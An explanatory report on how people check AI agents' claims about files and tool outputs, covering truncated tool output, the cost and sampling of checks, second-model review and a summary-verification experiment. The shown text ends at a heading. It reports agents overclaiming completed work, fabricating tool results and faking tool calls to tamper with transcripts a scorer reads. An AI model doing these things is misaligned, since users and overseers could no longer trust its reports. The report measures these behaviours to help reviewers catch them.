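# How people check what AI systems say about files and tool results

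## What is being checked: files, tool outputs and the model's report

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using other software to do things like open files, search archives or send emails. The model writes a request for an operation, such as "list the files in this folder", which is known as a tool call. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text, known as the tool output, which the model reads before choosing its next step. When the agent treats the task as finished, it writes a report in prose, stating for example that the bug is gone, that four contracts mention the clause, or that the files are in the new folder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report is often the only account a developer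 reads before accepting the work.

The harness is the code that connects the model to its tools. It runs the tool calls, turns each result into text, shortens long results and passes them to the model. An agent therefore has access to folders and databases only through what its harness delivers. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) bases its measurements on this point.

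The record of an agent's run is called a trace. Engineering guidance on testing agents from the AI company Anthropic uses the word for the complete record, including every tool call, intermediate result and piece of reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses it more loosely, for whatever an interface displays about the agent's progress, including the plan, descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots. Much of a trace in this looser sense is the agent's own prose, which a checker has to distinguish from the tool outputs. In the paper's first study, twelve people used a web-browsing agent, and one of the tasks was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart. One participant, who had added side dishes to the order, read in the log that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held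 two.

### One claim, from the folder to the report

Suppose a folder holds 47 invoices totalling €61,300, and a bookkeeper asks an agent for the total. The agent's listing tool shows 20 files per page. The agent calls it once, opens the 20 files listed, adds up the amounts and reports, "The total for all invoices is €24,850."

The folder contains 47 files, but the tool returned only 20 names. The model took those 20 names to be the folder's full contents, and its report refers to "all invoices" without giving a number.

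Somebody who reads only the report has almost no way to tell whether it is correct, because the sentence is fluent and the sum is plausible. If the bookkeeper knows that about fifty invoices come in each month, the amount may seem low to her, but a report that gave the count ("20 invoices") would have helped her more.

A reader of the trace sees one listing call and 20 file reads, and can redo the addition. If the listing tool's output was "Files 1–20 of 47", she can see that the list was incomplete. If it was "Found 20 files", her only clue is that 20 is a round number and equals the page length, which she may not know.

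She can open the folder and see that it holds 47 invoices. But the report gave no count to compare with that, so she must either add up the 47 invoices herself, which is the task she gave the agent, or check the trace to see how many the agent opened. The folder also doesn't show what it held during the run. If a colleague had added 27 of the invoices after the agent finished, the folder would look the same now, and the report would have been correct when the agent wrote it.

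Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a similar real case, from a research assistant that searches the digitised archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive holds 4,772 documents for the year 1920, but the date search fetches at most 20, and its output opened with "Found 20 document(s)". The search worked, but the code that turned its result into text omitted the limit from that text.

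Jeffries then tested how much the wording matters. Three models answered questions from such outputs, once with the misleading wording and once with a fuller wording that gave the true total and warned that the list was incomplete. With the misleading wording, 62% of 120 answers made a claim about the whole archive that the output could not support, compared with none with the fuller wording. The fuller wording also told the models how to treat the missing results, so the test cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the instruction. The models also could not make further calls, whereas a deployed agent could have requested more results.

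### Where the error enters

In the Pilsudski case, the fault was in the tool output, which was incomplete before it reached the model. Harnesses also cause information to be lost before it reaches the model. Sehgal and her co-workers' agent searched long system records for the cause of computer faults. Over 720 runs, its harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, which deleted whatever was near the end. One field reached the model in 4.7% of the 742 calls examined, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%.

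A run log normally holds only what the harness delivered, so someone reading it would not see that anything was missing. Sehgal and colleagues could count the losses only because their transcripts stored the tool output both before and after it was cut. The effect on the final answer varied. In a controlled test, the agent still named the faulty process every time by finding the information in other ways, but it used up to 43% more tool calls. In a replay of one production record where the information was not available any other way, the agent failed in all five runs, compared with three of six runs when the cutting was repaired. These results come from one harness and a handful of runs, but the mechanism is general enough to be a concern, because two of the seven agent frameworks whose code Sehgal and colleagues examined also cut tool output by position.

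Tool output can also be out of date. If the listing tool in the invoice example used an index built last week, it might return 41 names that were all correct then.

Sometimes the output is adequate and the model misreads it. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) gives an example from a factory analytics system. A user asked about quality problems at a bonding station. The agent made up an identifier for the station, and the query returned zero rows. The agent took the empty result to mean "no failures recorded" and reported that quality there was excellent. The coding sessions that Yang and his co-workers collected contain simpler mistakes. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported fourteen. Another ran a code checker, kept only the summary line ("Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied."), and announced "All clean", although that line can appear alongside errors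 and a later run found one. A trace helps most with errors like these because it contains both the output and the claim.

A notice that something is missing helps but does not guarantee a correct reading. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, counted 518 cases where an agent saw a notice that its tool output had been cut. When the notice included advice on narrowing the search, the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9% of the time. The rate was 44.0% when the notice gave no advice, though that figure comes from only 50 cases.

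An agent can also report a result that no tool returned. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fabricated detail", meaning a value, quotation, count or observation that depends on evidence the model did not receive, such as the contents of an attachment that never loaded. In the invoice folder, for example, the agent might fill in €1,200 for an illegible amount on a scan because the supplier's other invoices are for about that much. Something similar happened when Grunde-McLaughlin's participants asked an agent how much an annual aquarium pass would save a family. In six of twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, which three participants noticed.

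The agent may also claim an action that failed or never ran. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without an attacker, gives the example of an agent that reports five successful uploads when two of them failed. A false claim is harder to catch when the action did run, but on something else. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, compares the coding agents' final reports with the record of what they did. In four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol had tested earlier versions of a file and then delivered one that differed from all of them, so a reader who checks that trace only for whether a test ran will find one.

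Agent-Diff has published categories for claims of this kind. It is a benchmark of 224 office tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, separate two errors:

- outcome hallucination: the agent claims that it completed the task, despite evidence that it did not;
- action hallucination: the agent claims an action that does not appear in the trace.

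The claim "I opened all 47 invoices" is an action hallucination if the model made only 20 file reads, and a checker finds it by looking for the missing calls. With an outcome hallucination, all the calls may have been made, so the checker has to read what they returned.

One Agent-Diff run has both. The task was to create a "hub" in Box, a shared collection, and add the evaluation files from a certain folder. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation, tried a different Box feature. It got back a response with empty fields, looked again and found only a collection named "Favorites". Its summary claimed that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. No output in the trace supports any of that. (To label errors across 4,032 traces, Pysklo and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's work, so their counts depend on its accuracy.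 This particular run can be followed step by step.)

A report can leave something out without containing a false sentence. If three invoices are password-protected, the agent can skip them and total the rest without saying so. In another Agent-Diff run, the agent planned to delete an old calendar, did the other steps, skipped the deletion and then reported all tasks complete. Pysklo and colleagues classify errors by how they arose, and count this one as a reasoning failure because the agent dropped a step from its own plan. A user reading the summary cannot tell whether the agent forgot the deletion or made it up. Someone who checks a report sentence by sentence will miss many omissions. To find them, she has to start from the request or the folder and work out what the report should contain.

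The same wrong statement can come from the tool or the model. Suppose a model adds up only 20 of a bookkeeper's 47 invoices and reports, "The total for all invoices is €24,850." The error came from the tool if its output was "Found 20 files", with no sign of the other 27, and from the model if the output was "Files 1–20 of 47". The bookkeeper's books are wrong either way, but fixing the first error requires changing the tool, and a better model may not help.

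### Supported, true, and what the person wanted

A check can answer three questions about a report: whether what the model saw supports the claim, whether the claim is true of the file, and whether the work met the request. People often confuse these questions. The table applies them to the invoice example. In every case where the agent stopped at the first page, the listing tool's output was "Found 20 files".

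| What the agent did and wrote | Supported by what it saw? | True of the folder? | Meets the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 20 files: "The 20 invoices I read come to €24,850." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read 20 files: "The total for all invoices is €24,850." | It appears so | No | No |
| Read 20 files and guessed: "The folder holds 47 invoices." | No | Yes | No |
| Read 47 files: "All 47 invoices come to €61,300." | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she wanted only the unpaid ones |

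Checks go wrong at the "It appears so" in the second row. Strictly, "Found 20 files" supports only a claim about one search. Jeffries gave LLM judges 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading outputs, and collected 92 verdicts in each of four set-ups. When asked whether the tool output supported the answer, the judges accepted it in 96% of verdicts. When asked whether the answer was correct, with the same evidence, they accepted it in 98%. When the missing facts were added, they accepted it in 61% of verdicts on support and none on correctness. Asking about correctness therefore helped only when the judges had the missing facts. Jeffries chose these cases from known faults in a single system, so the 0% result shows that the judges could reject such answers, but doesn't estimate how reliably they would do so elsewhere.

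An agent may have taken every step it reports and still not have met the request. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, so it did not receive the changes. An agent can also fail at a task and report the failure accurately. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end with "Your flight has been booked", although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

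Users may change what they want once they see a first result, as participants did in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. One participant had asked for all of a site's tuna appetisers, noticed that the agent returned five of six, and called that "probably good enough". Only the person who set the task can decide whether an incomplete result like this is acceptable.

### Counting what a check catches

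Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Correct outputs | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| All outputs | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects, 9 of 90, or 10%. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that she accepts, 85%.

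An acceptance rate on its own tells us very little about the quality of a review. Someone who rejected 15 outputs at random would also accept 85%, and would catch on average one and a half of the ten errors. The detection rate needs the false rejection rate next to it too, because rejecting everything catches every error. And since correct outputs are so much more common in this example, 9 of the reviewer's 15 rejections are mistakes even though she misjudges only a tenth of the correct ones. (Research on automated detectors usually calls the detection rate "recall" and the share of rejections that were right, here 6 of 15, "precision".)

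Checkers have to decide beforehand what counts as one output, because the error rate depends on it. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the coding reports they sampled, but the percentage of individual claims that were unfaithful would be different.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output because an AI produced or endorsed it. It could explain some of the four errors that got through, but we can't tell from the table how many. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is a fairly clear case of over-reliance. A bookkeeper who approves €24,850 after reading a trace containing "Found 20 files" is in a different position, because nothing she saw contradicted the total. If the line had instead been "Files 1–20 of 47" and she disregarded it because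 the report was worded confidently, that would be over-reliance.

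## Deciding what to check and how much

A bookkeeper who reads "The total for all invoices is €24,850" can accept the number, take a minute to count the files in the folder, or spend the morning adding up the invoices herself. An agent that works all day makes more claims than she could ever go through, so she first has to decide which of them are worth checking. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the claim is wrong;
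- d, the detection rate of the check;
- L, the loss she avoids by catching the error now;
- c, the cost of the check, which is mostly her time.

A check pays for itself when p × d × L is greater than c.

In an invented example, 3% of the payment orders an agent prepares contain a wrong amount, each wrong order costs the firm $400, and checking an order costs $5. A check that catches 70% of the errors saves an average of 0.03 × 0.70 × $400 = $8.40 per order, so it is worth doing. A check that catches only 40% saves $4.80, which is 20 cents less than it costs. The break-even detection rate is about 42%. Rereading the agent's summary may take as long as comparing the order with the invoice, but it will usually miss a wrong amount because the summary repeats it.

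L is smaller than the full damage if the action is easy to undo or if somebody would notice the error anyway, as a supplier who gets too little probably would. The rule also leaves out false rejections. If the reviewer wrongly stops 10% of the correct orders, and each of those costs $40 to clear up, that adds 0.97 × 0.10 × $40 = $3.88 to the cost of every check. This brings the total to $8.88, so even the 70% check costs more than it saves.

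A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. After the 70% check, about 0.9% of the accepted orders are still wrong. Another check of the same quality would save about $2.50 per order, or less if it tends to miss the same errors.

These calculations use averages, which suits a firm that makes thousands of small payments. Someone about to make a single payment that could ruin her should check it even if the calculation slightly favors not checking.

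One report usually contains several claims, each with its own p and L. The bookkeeper's tax return depends on the total and on the word "all", but very little on how the agent spelled a supplier's name.

### How often current models make false claims

A claim that uses the word "all" is a good one to check first. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models up to five review jobs each, such as auditing the code of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The jobs were feasible, and the files fit within the amount of text each model could take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

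By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs: 52.8% claimed a complete review outright and 27.5% didn't mention the gap. (An LLM judge sorted the reports, using a list of the unread files.) Misleading reports therefore occurred in 55% of all runs. A reader can see when a report discloses a gap, so she needs p for the other reports. Excluding the 152 runs that disclosed a gap leaves 988, of which 622 (63%) had an undisclosed gap.

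The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families did no better on this measure. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose large, nested collections of files, since simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks.

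Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a much lower rate in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with somewhat older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He counted a run as a "false success" if it ended in the wrong state and the agent's closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and did not admit failure. There were 616 of these, or 6% of all runs and 36% of the failed ones. The phrase search did not check which action the phrase described, so an agent that had issued the refund but failed the rest of the task could also count. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of 200 failed runs.

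The rate also depended heavily on the setting. About 10% of the airline and retail runs were false successes, compared with only 15 of 4,050 telecom runs. Advani suggests that the telecom rate was lower because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with such a check and may have differed in other ways.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions from real use, reports severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions from the public SWE-chat collection. Overselling means that the agent's messages would make a reasonable user think the work was better, more complete or more verified than the record supports. A severe case also had to have serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or be flagrant, such as an invented test result. The LLM judge was told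 not to class honest misreadings as severe. But a false "all tests pass" does a reviewer the same damage if the agent merely misread a log, so her p is higher than 1.8%.

| Source | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | At least one file unread, and the report claims completeness or omits the gap | 1,140 file reviews | 55% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80% |
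| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim in the report | Sampled coding reports | 37% |
| Advani | Wrong final state, and a closing message that claims success | 9,876 customer-service runs | 6% |
| Advani | The same | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling | SWE-chat coding sessions | 1.8% |

The third column matters as much as the fourth. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the agent failed needs the 6%, while one who knows something went wrong needs the 36%. Some published percentages are not error rates. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. That is a share of the problems found, so we can't tell from it how many sessions had one.

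Developers have begun to cover false reports by their models in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, as Smyth and colleagues note. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, counts 41 cases of unverified guesses stated as fact in 886 everyday sessions. Claude screened those sessions for obvious problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, so the count may miss subtler false claims.

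There is better evidence on when agents invent tool results than on how often they do. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents obstacles such as a broken download tool. Some agents then made up the contents of the missing file, saved it and reported success. A rate from such a test would be the value of p for a job with a broken tool. In a more extreme case, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with them. Few office tasks are like that, but where p includes this risk, a reviewer needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

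### Measuring the error rate with a sample

Published values of p range from under 2% to 63%, and none comes from the reader's own files. She can estimate p for those files by checking a sample.

Suppose an agent has extracted 20 fields (supplier, date, amount and so on) from each of 200 invoices, or 4,000 fields in total. If 2% of them (80 fields) are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 60 fields has about a 70% chance of drawing at least one wrong field (1 − 0.98^60).

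If all 60 fields are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 5%, or some 200 wrong fields, because a sample of 60 has no errors about one time in twenty when 5% of the fields are wrong. For a sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the bound. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 fields with no errors. If she finds one error in her 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%, or about 300 wrong fields.

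These figures assume she recognises every wrong field she looks at. If she catches only 70% of them, her chance of finding an error in the sample drops from 70% to 57%, and if she finds none, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7%. She can estimate her detection rate by planting known errors.

Sampling is a poor defence against rare errors that cost a lot. One wrong bank account number among the 4,000 fields could send a large payment to a stranger, and a sample of 60 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Under the cost rule, L is so large for account numbers that she should check all of them and sample only the fields where errors cost less.

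Errors that cluster in one type of file are easy to miss if the reviewer checks a few whole files instead of fields drawn at random. Suppose all 80 wrong fields come from four scanned invoices in which the agent misread everything. Sixty fields drawn at random from the whole set still have a 70% chance of including a wrong one. Opening three invoices and checking all 20 fields in each is quicker and looks like the same amount of checking, but the chance of including a bad scan is only about 6%. Even a random sample of fields only estimates the average error rate of 2%, which is far too high for the ordinary invoices and far too low for the scans. Sampling each file type separately avoids both problems, provided the reviewer thinks of the right types.

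A reviewer who checks only a sample of the extracted fields can't find invoices that the agent skipped. To find those, the reviewer has to pick invoices from the folder and look for them in the output.

### When people check, and how

Few people work out p × d × L, but some describe something close to it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the end of 2024. Of the 187 respondents who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said never. One wrote that they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact (L), when they knew less about the subject, or when the answer seemed illogical (a rough guess at p).

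People's reports of their own checking are not very reliable. Some respondents who said they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on the model's summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 11% who never check, though the questions and samples differed.

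Anthropic used an automated interviewer built on its model Claude to ask 129 participants in its online courses how they check Claude's work, and published the answers in September 2026. In this group, 51% described checking output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. Anthropic makes no claim about users in general. The participants were volunteers who had signed up to get better at using the company's product, most of those surveyed used AI tools every day, and only 94 completed the interview. Even these practised users rated their ability to judge completeness lowest, at 3.5 out of 5, and OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues, found many false claims about completeness.

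People mention checking less often when nobody asks them about it. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts by people who had used a language model for a legal matter of their own. Only 17.3% mentioned independent verification, and in 19.6% the writer asked other Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to act on their comments. Some will have checked without writing about it, so these figures are lower bounds on how many people checked. One user nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant after relying on a court address that the model had made up.

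For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched sixteen academic researchers spend half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model. The participants said aloud what they were thinking, and didn't know that the study was about verification. Six of them noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without further checking, sometimes because the error didn't affect what they needed. Six put off checking information until they used it in their own work, so they may never check it.

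One participant checked one of four quotations in a summary and found that the model had joined two separate sentences from the paper. The participant still called the quotation correct and did not check the other three, although one in four is a very small sample. Visani Scozzi and colleagues could not count most of the participants' quick decisions not to check, because the participants made them without saying so.

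When the participants did check, the results were mixed. The most common method was the laborious one of opening the original source and looking for the claim. One person searched a paper for a term that ChatGPT had used, got no hits, then dropped a word and found the passage. For others, the search failed because the model had reworded the text. Participants could catch invented references by looking them up in Google Scholar. One participant asked the same model for sources three times and got fabricated references along with the same two links. Another opened a link to a study but discarded the paper because they believed the search tool's incorrect label, "systematic review".

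Knowing the subject helped people notice that something was wrong, while people new to a topic often did not verify at all. Anthropic's respondents named lack of expertise as a barrier more often than any other, although the company had expected time pressure to be the main one. In the cost rule, a newcomer has a low d, so she can spend an hour on a check and catch very little. She may do better to ask the model for the exact passage and page behind each claim, or to find someone who knows the field.

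A model can also prompt a check by expressing doubt. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (*Keeping Agents Honest*, 2026) studied uncertainty cues such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the cues motivate users to verify, and report positive effects on user experience. Users who verified through the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who went to the information sources, but found the process more seamless. Trust and seamlessness don't measure whether people caught more errors.

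A cue from the model helps only if it appears when the model is wrong. In OverclaimBench, models admitted the gap in only about a fifth of their incomplete reviews, so someone who waited for an admission before checking would have missed the other four fifths. Two of the academic researchers had the better habit of becoming suspicious of bold statements, one of them particularly when the statements came without a reference.

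### Is a second model independent evidence?

Asking another model takes little effort, and people treat it as a real check. In the study by Owens and colleagues, 15 of the 153 posts described comparing several models. Those 15 made up more than half of the posts that mentioned any independent verification. Ten of the accounts that Anthropic collected involved a second AI.

How much agreement between two models is worth depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a second model agrees with 95% of correct claims. If it also agrees with 5% of the wrong ones, its agreement brings the chance of error down from 10% to 0.6%. If it agrees with half of the wrong ones, the chance only falls to 5.5%. Disagreement is still useful in the second case, because a claim that the second model disputes is then wrong about half the time. (These numbers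 are invented too.)

Two models often agree on an error because they have seen the same faulty evidence, as the agents and LLM judges in Jeffries's tests had. For example, if the first model reported the bookkeeper's €24,850 after reading "Found 20 files", a second model that reads the same line will confirm the figure.

Models can also be misled by the same style of writing. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones by reading the conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 with the agent's closing message removed and 0.58 with it left in. Sonnet scored no higher than 0.64 even when given the full task specification. The three judges examined more closely rated conversations with confident completion phrases as more successful, regardless of what had happened. The judges were GPT-4o, o3-mini and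 others of that age, and newer models may do better, but the test shows that using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check.

Neither study measured how often two current models make the same factual mistake when they work separately. Anthropic recommends using a fresh agent as reviewer because, it says, an agent that took no part in the work is more likely to catch errors, but it gives no detection rate. The person checking can at least control what evidence the check uses. One of the researchers that Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed did not trust ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated the values in a programming environment. Similarly, the bookkeeper could have the second model list and count the files in the invoice folder with a different tool, without showing it the first model's report. If it counts 47, she has evidence that the first trace did not contain.

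Even a weak second opinion can save money if it costs only a few cents. When Advani's best judge flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 13% of the false successes, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught. Suppose the second model does equally well on the payment orders, and a person spends $5 checking each flagged order and catches 70% of the errors in them. Averaged over all orders, the firm spends 50 cents per order on human checking and saves $1.09. 10% of orders picked at random would save 84 cents for the same checking cost, so the second model adds about 25 cents per order. Checking every order by hand would cost $5 per order and save $8.40, a much larger net gain.

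## Checking a statement against the document it describes

Many claims are about a single document that the reader also has, such as a contract, a court judgment or a patient's record. The reader can check these claims by comparing a short text with the longer document, and does not need a trace of the agent's actions or any knowledge of its tools.

Suppose a model summarises a firm's twelve-page contract with a supplier: "The contract runs for two years, and either side can cancel with three months' notice. The supplier gives 2% off invoices paid within 14 days, which would have saved you €480 last year." The firm's bookkeeper can check this in five steps.

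1. Split the summary into single claims. The second sentence contains three: the size of the discount, the 14-day limit and the saving. Words like "all", "only" and "because" usually add a claim of their own.
2. Find the passage behind each claim, in the contract itself and not in a quotation that the model supplies. Clause 9 does allow either side to cancel with three months' notice. If a search for the model's wording finds nothing, names and numbers are better search terms, because a paraphrase usually keeps them.
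3. Read around the passage for conditions and exceptions. The next sentence of clause 9 rules out cancellation during the first year. Exceptions can also be a long way from the clause they limit, in the definitions at the front or the schedules at the back. Here a schedule excludes delivery charges from the discount.
4. Recompute every figure from its source. The firm paid €24,000 of this supplier's invoices within 14 days last year, and 2% of that is €480, so the model's arithmetic is right. But €6,000 of the €24,000 was for delivery, so the saving would have been €360.
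5. Search the whole contract for anything important that the summary left out. Clause 14 renews the contract for another two years unless one side objects by the end of September, and missing that date could cost the firm far more than the other errors.

An example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study that used simulated patient records, shows why it matters to split a sentence into its separate claims and to read around the passage. One AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, so someone who checked only for the increase would have missed the error. A clinician who read the full record saw that the reason was wrong. The patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test that would show worsening control had not been done yet.

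### Why citations cannot show completeness

Some models attach a page number or a link to each sentence, which makes step 2 much quicker. A cited passage can confirm that the contract contains a 2% discount, but the reader has to check the whole contract to know whether the summary covers everything important. If the model left out a clause, the summary has no citation for it. Negative claims have the same problem. The model can cite the payment clause to support a claim that the contract has no penalty for late payment, but the penalty may be in a different clause.

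To find omissions, the bookkeeper can go through the contract's headings and ask whether the summary should have mentioned each one. In a long document, a search for "unless", "except", "subject to" and "renew" will find many conditions quickly, though it will miss any that use other words.

Omissions are common enough to justify checking for them when a lot depends on the summary. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from a model. The model's summaries scored about as well as the physicians' on correctness but lower on completeness (4.5 against 5, on a five-point scale). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six tools that draft a medical note from a conversation between doctor and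 patient, and found omissions with all six. *For the record*, a review of such tools, points out that AI-drafted notes can have omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment and still read fluently.

### Full text, retrieved passages or an explanation

Reading the whole document for every claim is slow, so many products show the reader something shorter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured how this affects people's judgment.

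Researchers took three popular science articles about threatened animals and had a language model extract five details from each: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All fifteen answers were correct, so the researchers also asked the model for plausible wrong answers and mixed these in until about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta. Another gave false percentages for the effect of feeding predators to keep them away from birds' nests.

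The 162 participants, members of the American public, each judged fifteen answers as correct or incorrect. They worked in three groups of 54:

- the PDF group had the full article, which they could scroll through and search;
- the passage group had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search formula that compares words;
- the explanation group had a paragraph in which a language model gave its reasoning about the answer.

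People in the passage and explanation groups could not open the article.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| *Derived:* wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| *Derived:* correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The first three rows are results from the experiment, and the times cover only answers that participants judged correctly. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who read only the first two rows might conclude that explanations save 20 seconds per answer with almost no loss of accuracy.

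The acceptance rates suggest otherwise. If 30% of the answers were wrong, a perfect judge would have accepted 70%, but the explanation group accepted 86.5%. The detection rate follows from the published figures if we assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Call the detection rate d and the false rejection rate f:

- accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × d
- acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × (1 − d)

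Subtracting the second line from the first removes f and leaves d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, d is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. If 28% or 32% of the answers were wrong instead of 30%, the three detection rates would change by only about two percentage points.

Irons and colleagues also analysed accuracy on the wrong answers separately, and their tests agree with this calculation. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, trailing the passage group by 1.78 standard deviations and the PDF group by 1.18, which matches the order of the derived rates. Irons and colleagues report no test between the passage and PDF groups on this measure, so the passage group's lead of 81% to 74% may be due to chance.

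The problem was hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct. Out of 100 answers, the explanation group would have accepted 18 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 8 for the PDF group and 6 for the passage group. It made up most of the difference in overall accuracy by rejecting only one or two correct answers, while the PDF group rejected 6 and the passage group 11. Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. With 5% wrong answers and the same derived rates, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at 95%, despite missing the most errors, compared with 90% for the PDF group and 84% for the passage group.

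Explanations don't save much time per error found, either. At the measured speeds, the explanation group would need about 42 minutes to check 100 answers and would catch 12 errors. The PDF group would need 76 minutes and would catch 22. Both groups would take roughly three and a half minutes per error caught, compared with a little over two for the passage group.

The participants did not notice this difference, and all three groups rated their confidence in their own judgments at just over 4 out of 5. The explanation group trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups), but it did not trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the passages or the PDF. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, therefore concluded that the AI was accurate, and then examined its answers less critically.

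### Answers that draw on several passages

The kind of answer mattered too. Irons and colleagues compared short answers (the location and the technology) with answers that had to combine information, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding. They made this comparison after seeing the overall results, so it is weaker evidence than the main one.

For short answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For the combined answers, the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passage group, but that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). The passage group accepted fewer of the combined answers than the PDF group. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected answers that the three paragraphs did not fully confirm.

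If an article mentions four threats in four different paragraphs, a reader who sees only three of those paragraphs can't confirm the whole list or rule out a fifth threat. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work by Butcher and colleagues (2024) in which people using retrieved passages worked faster than people searching the full text, but missed more of the relevant information. Retrieved passages are therefore a good way to check a date or a place, but the reader needs the whole document to check a list or a summary.

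### How far the experiment carries over

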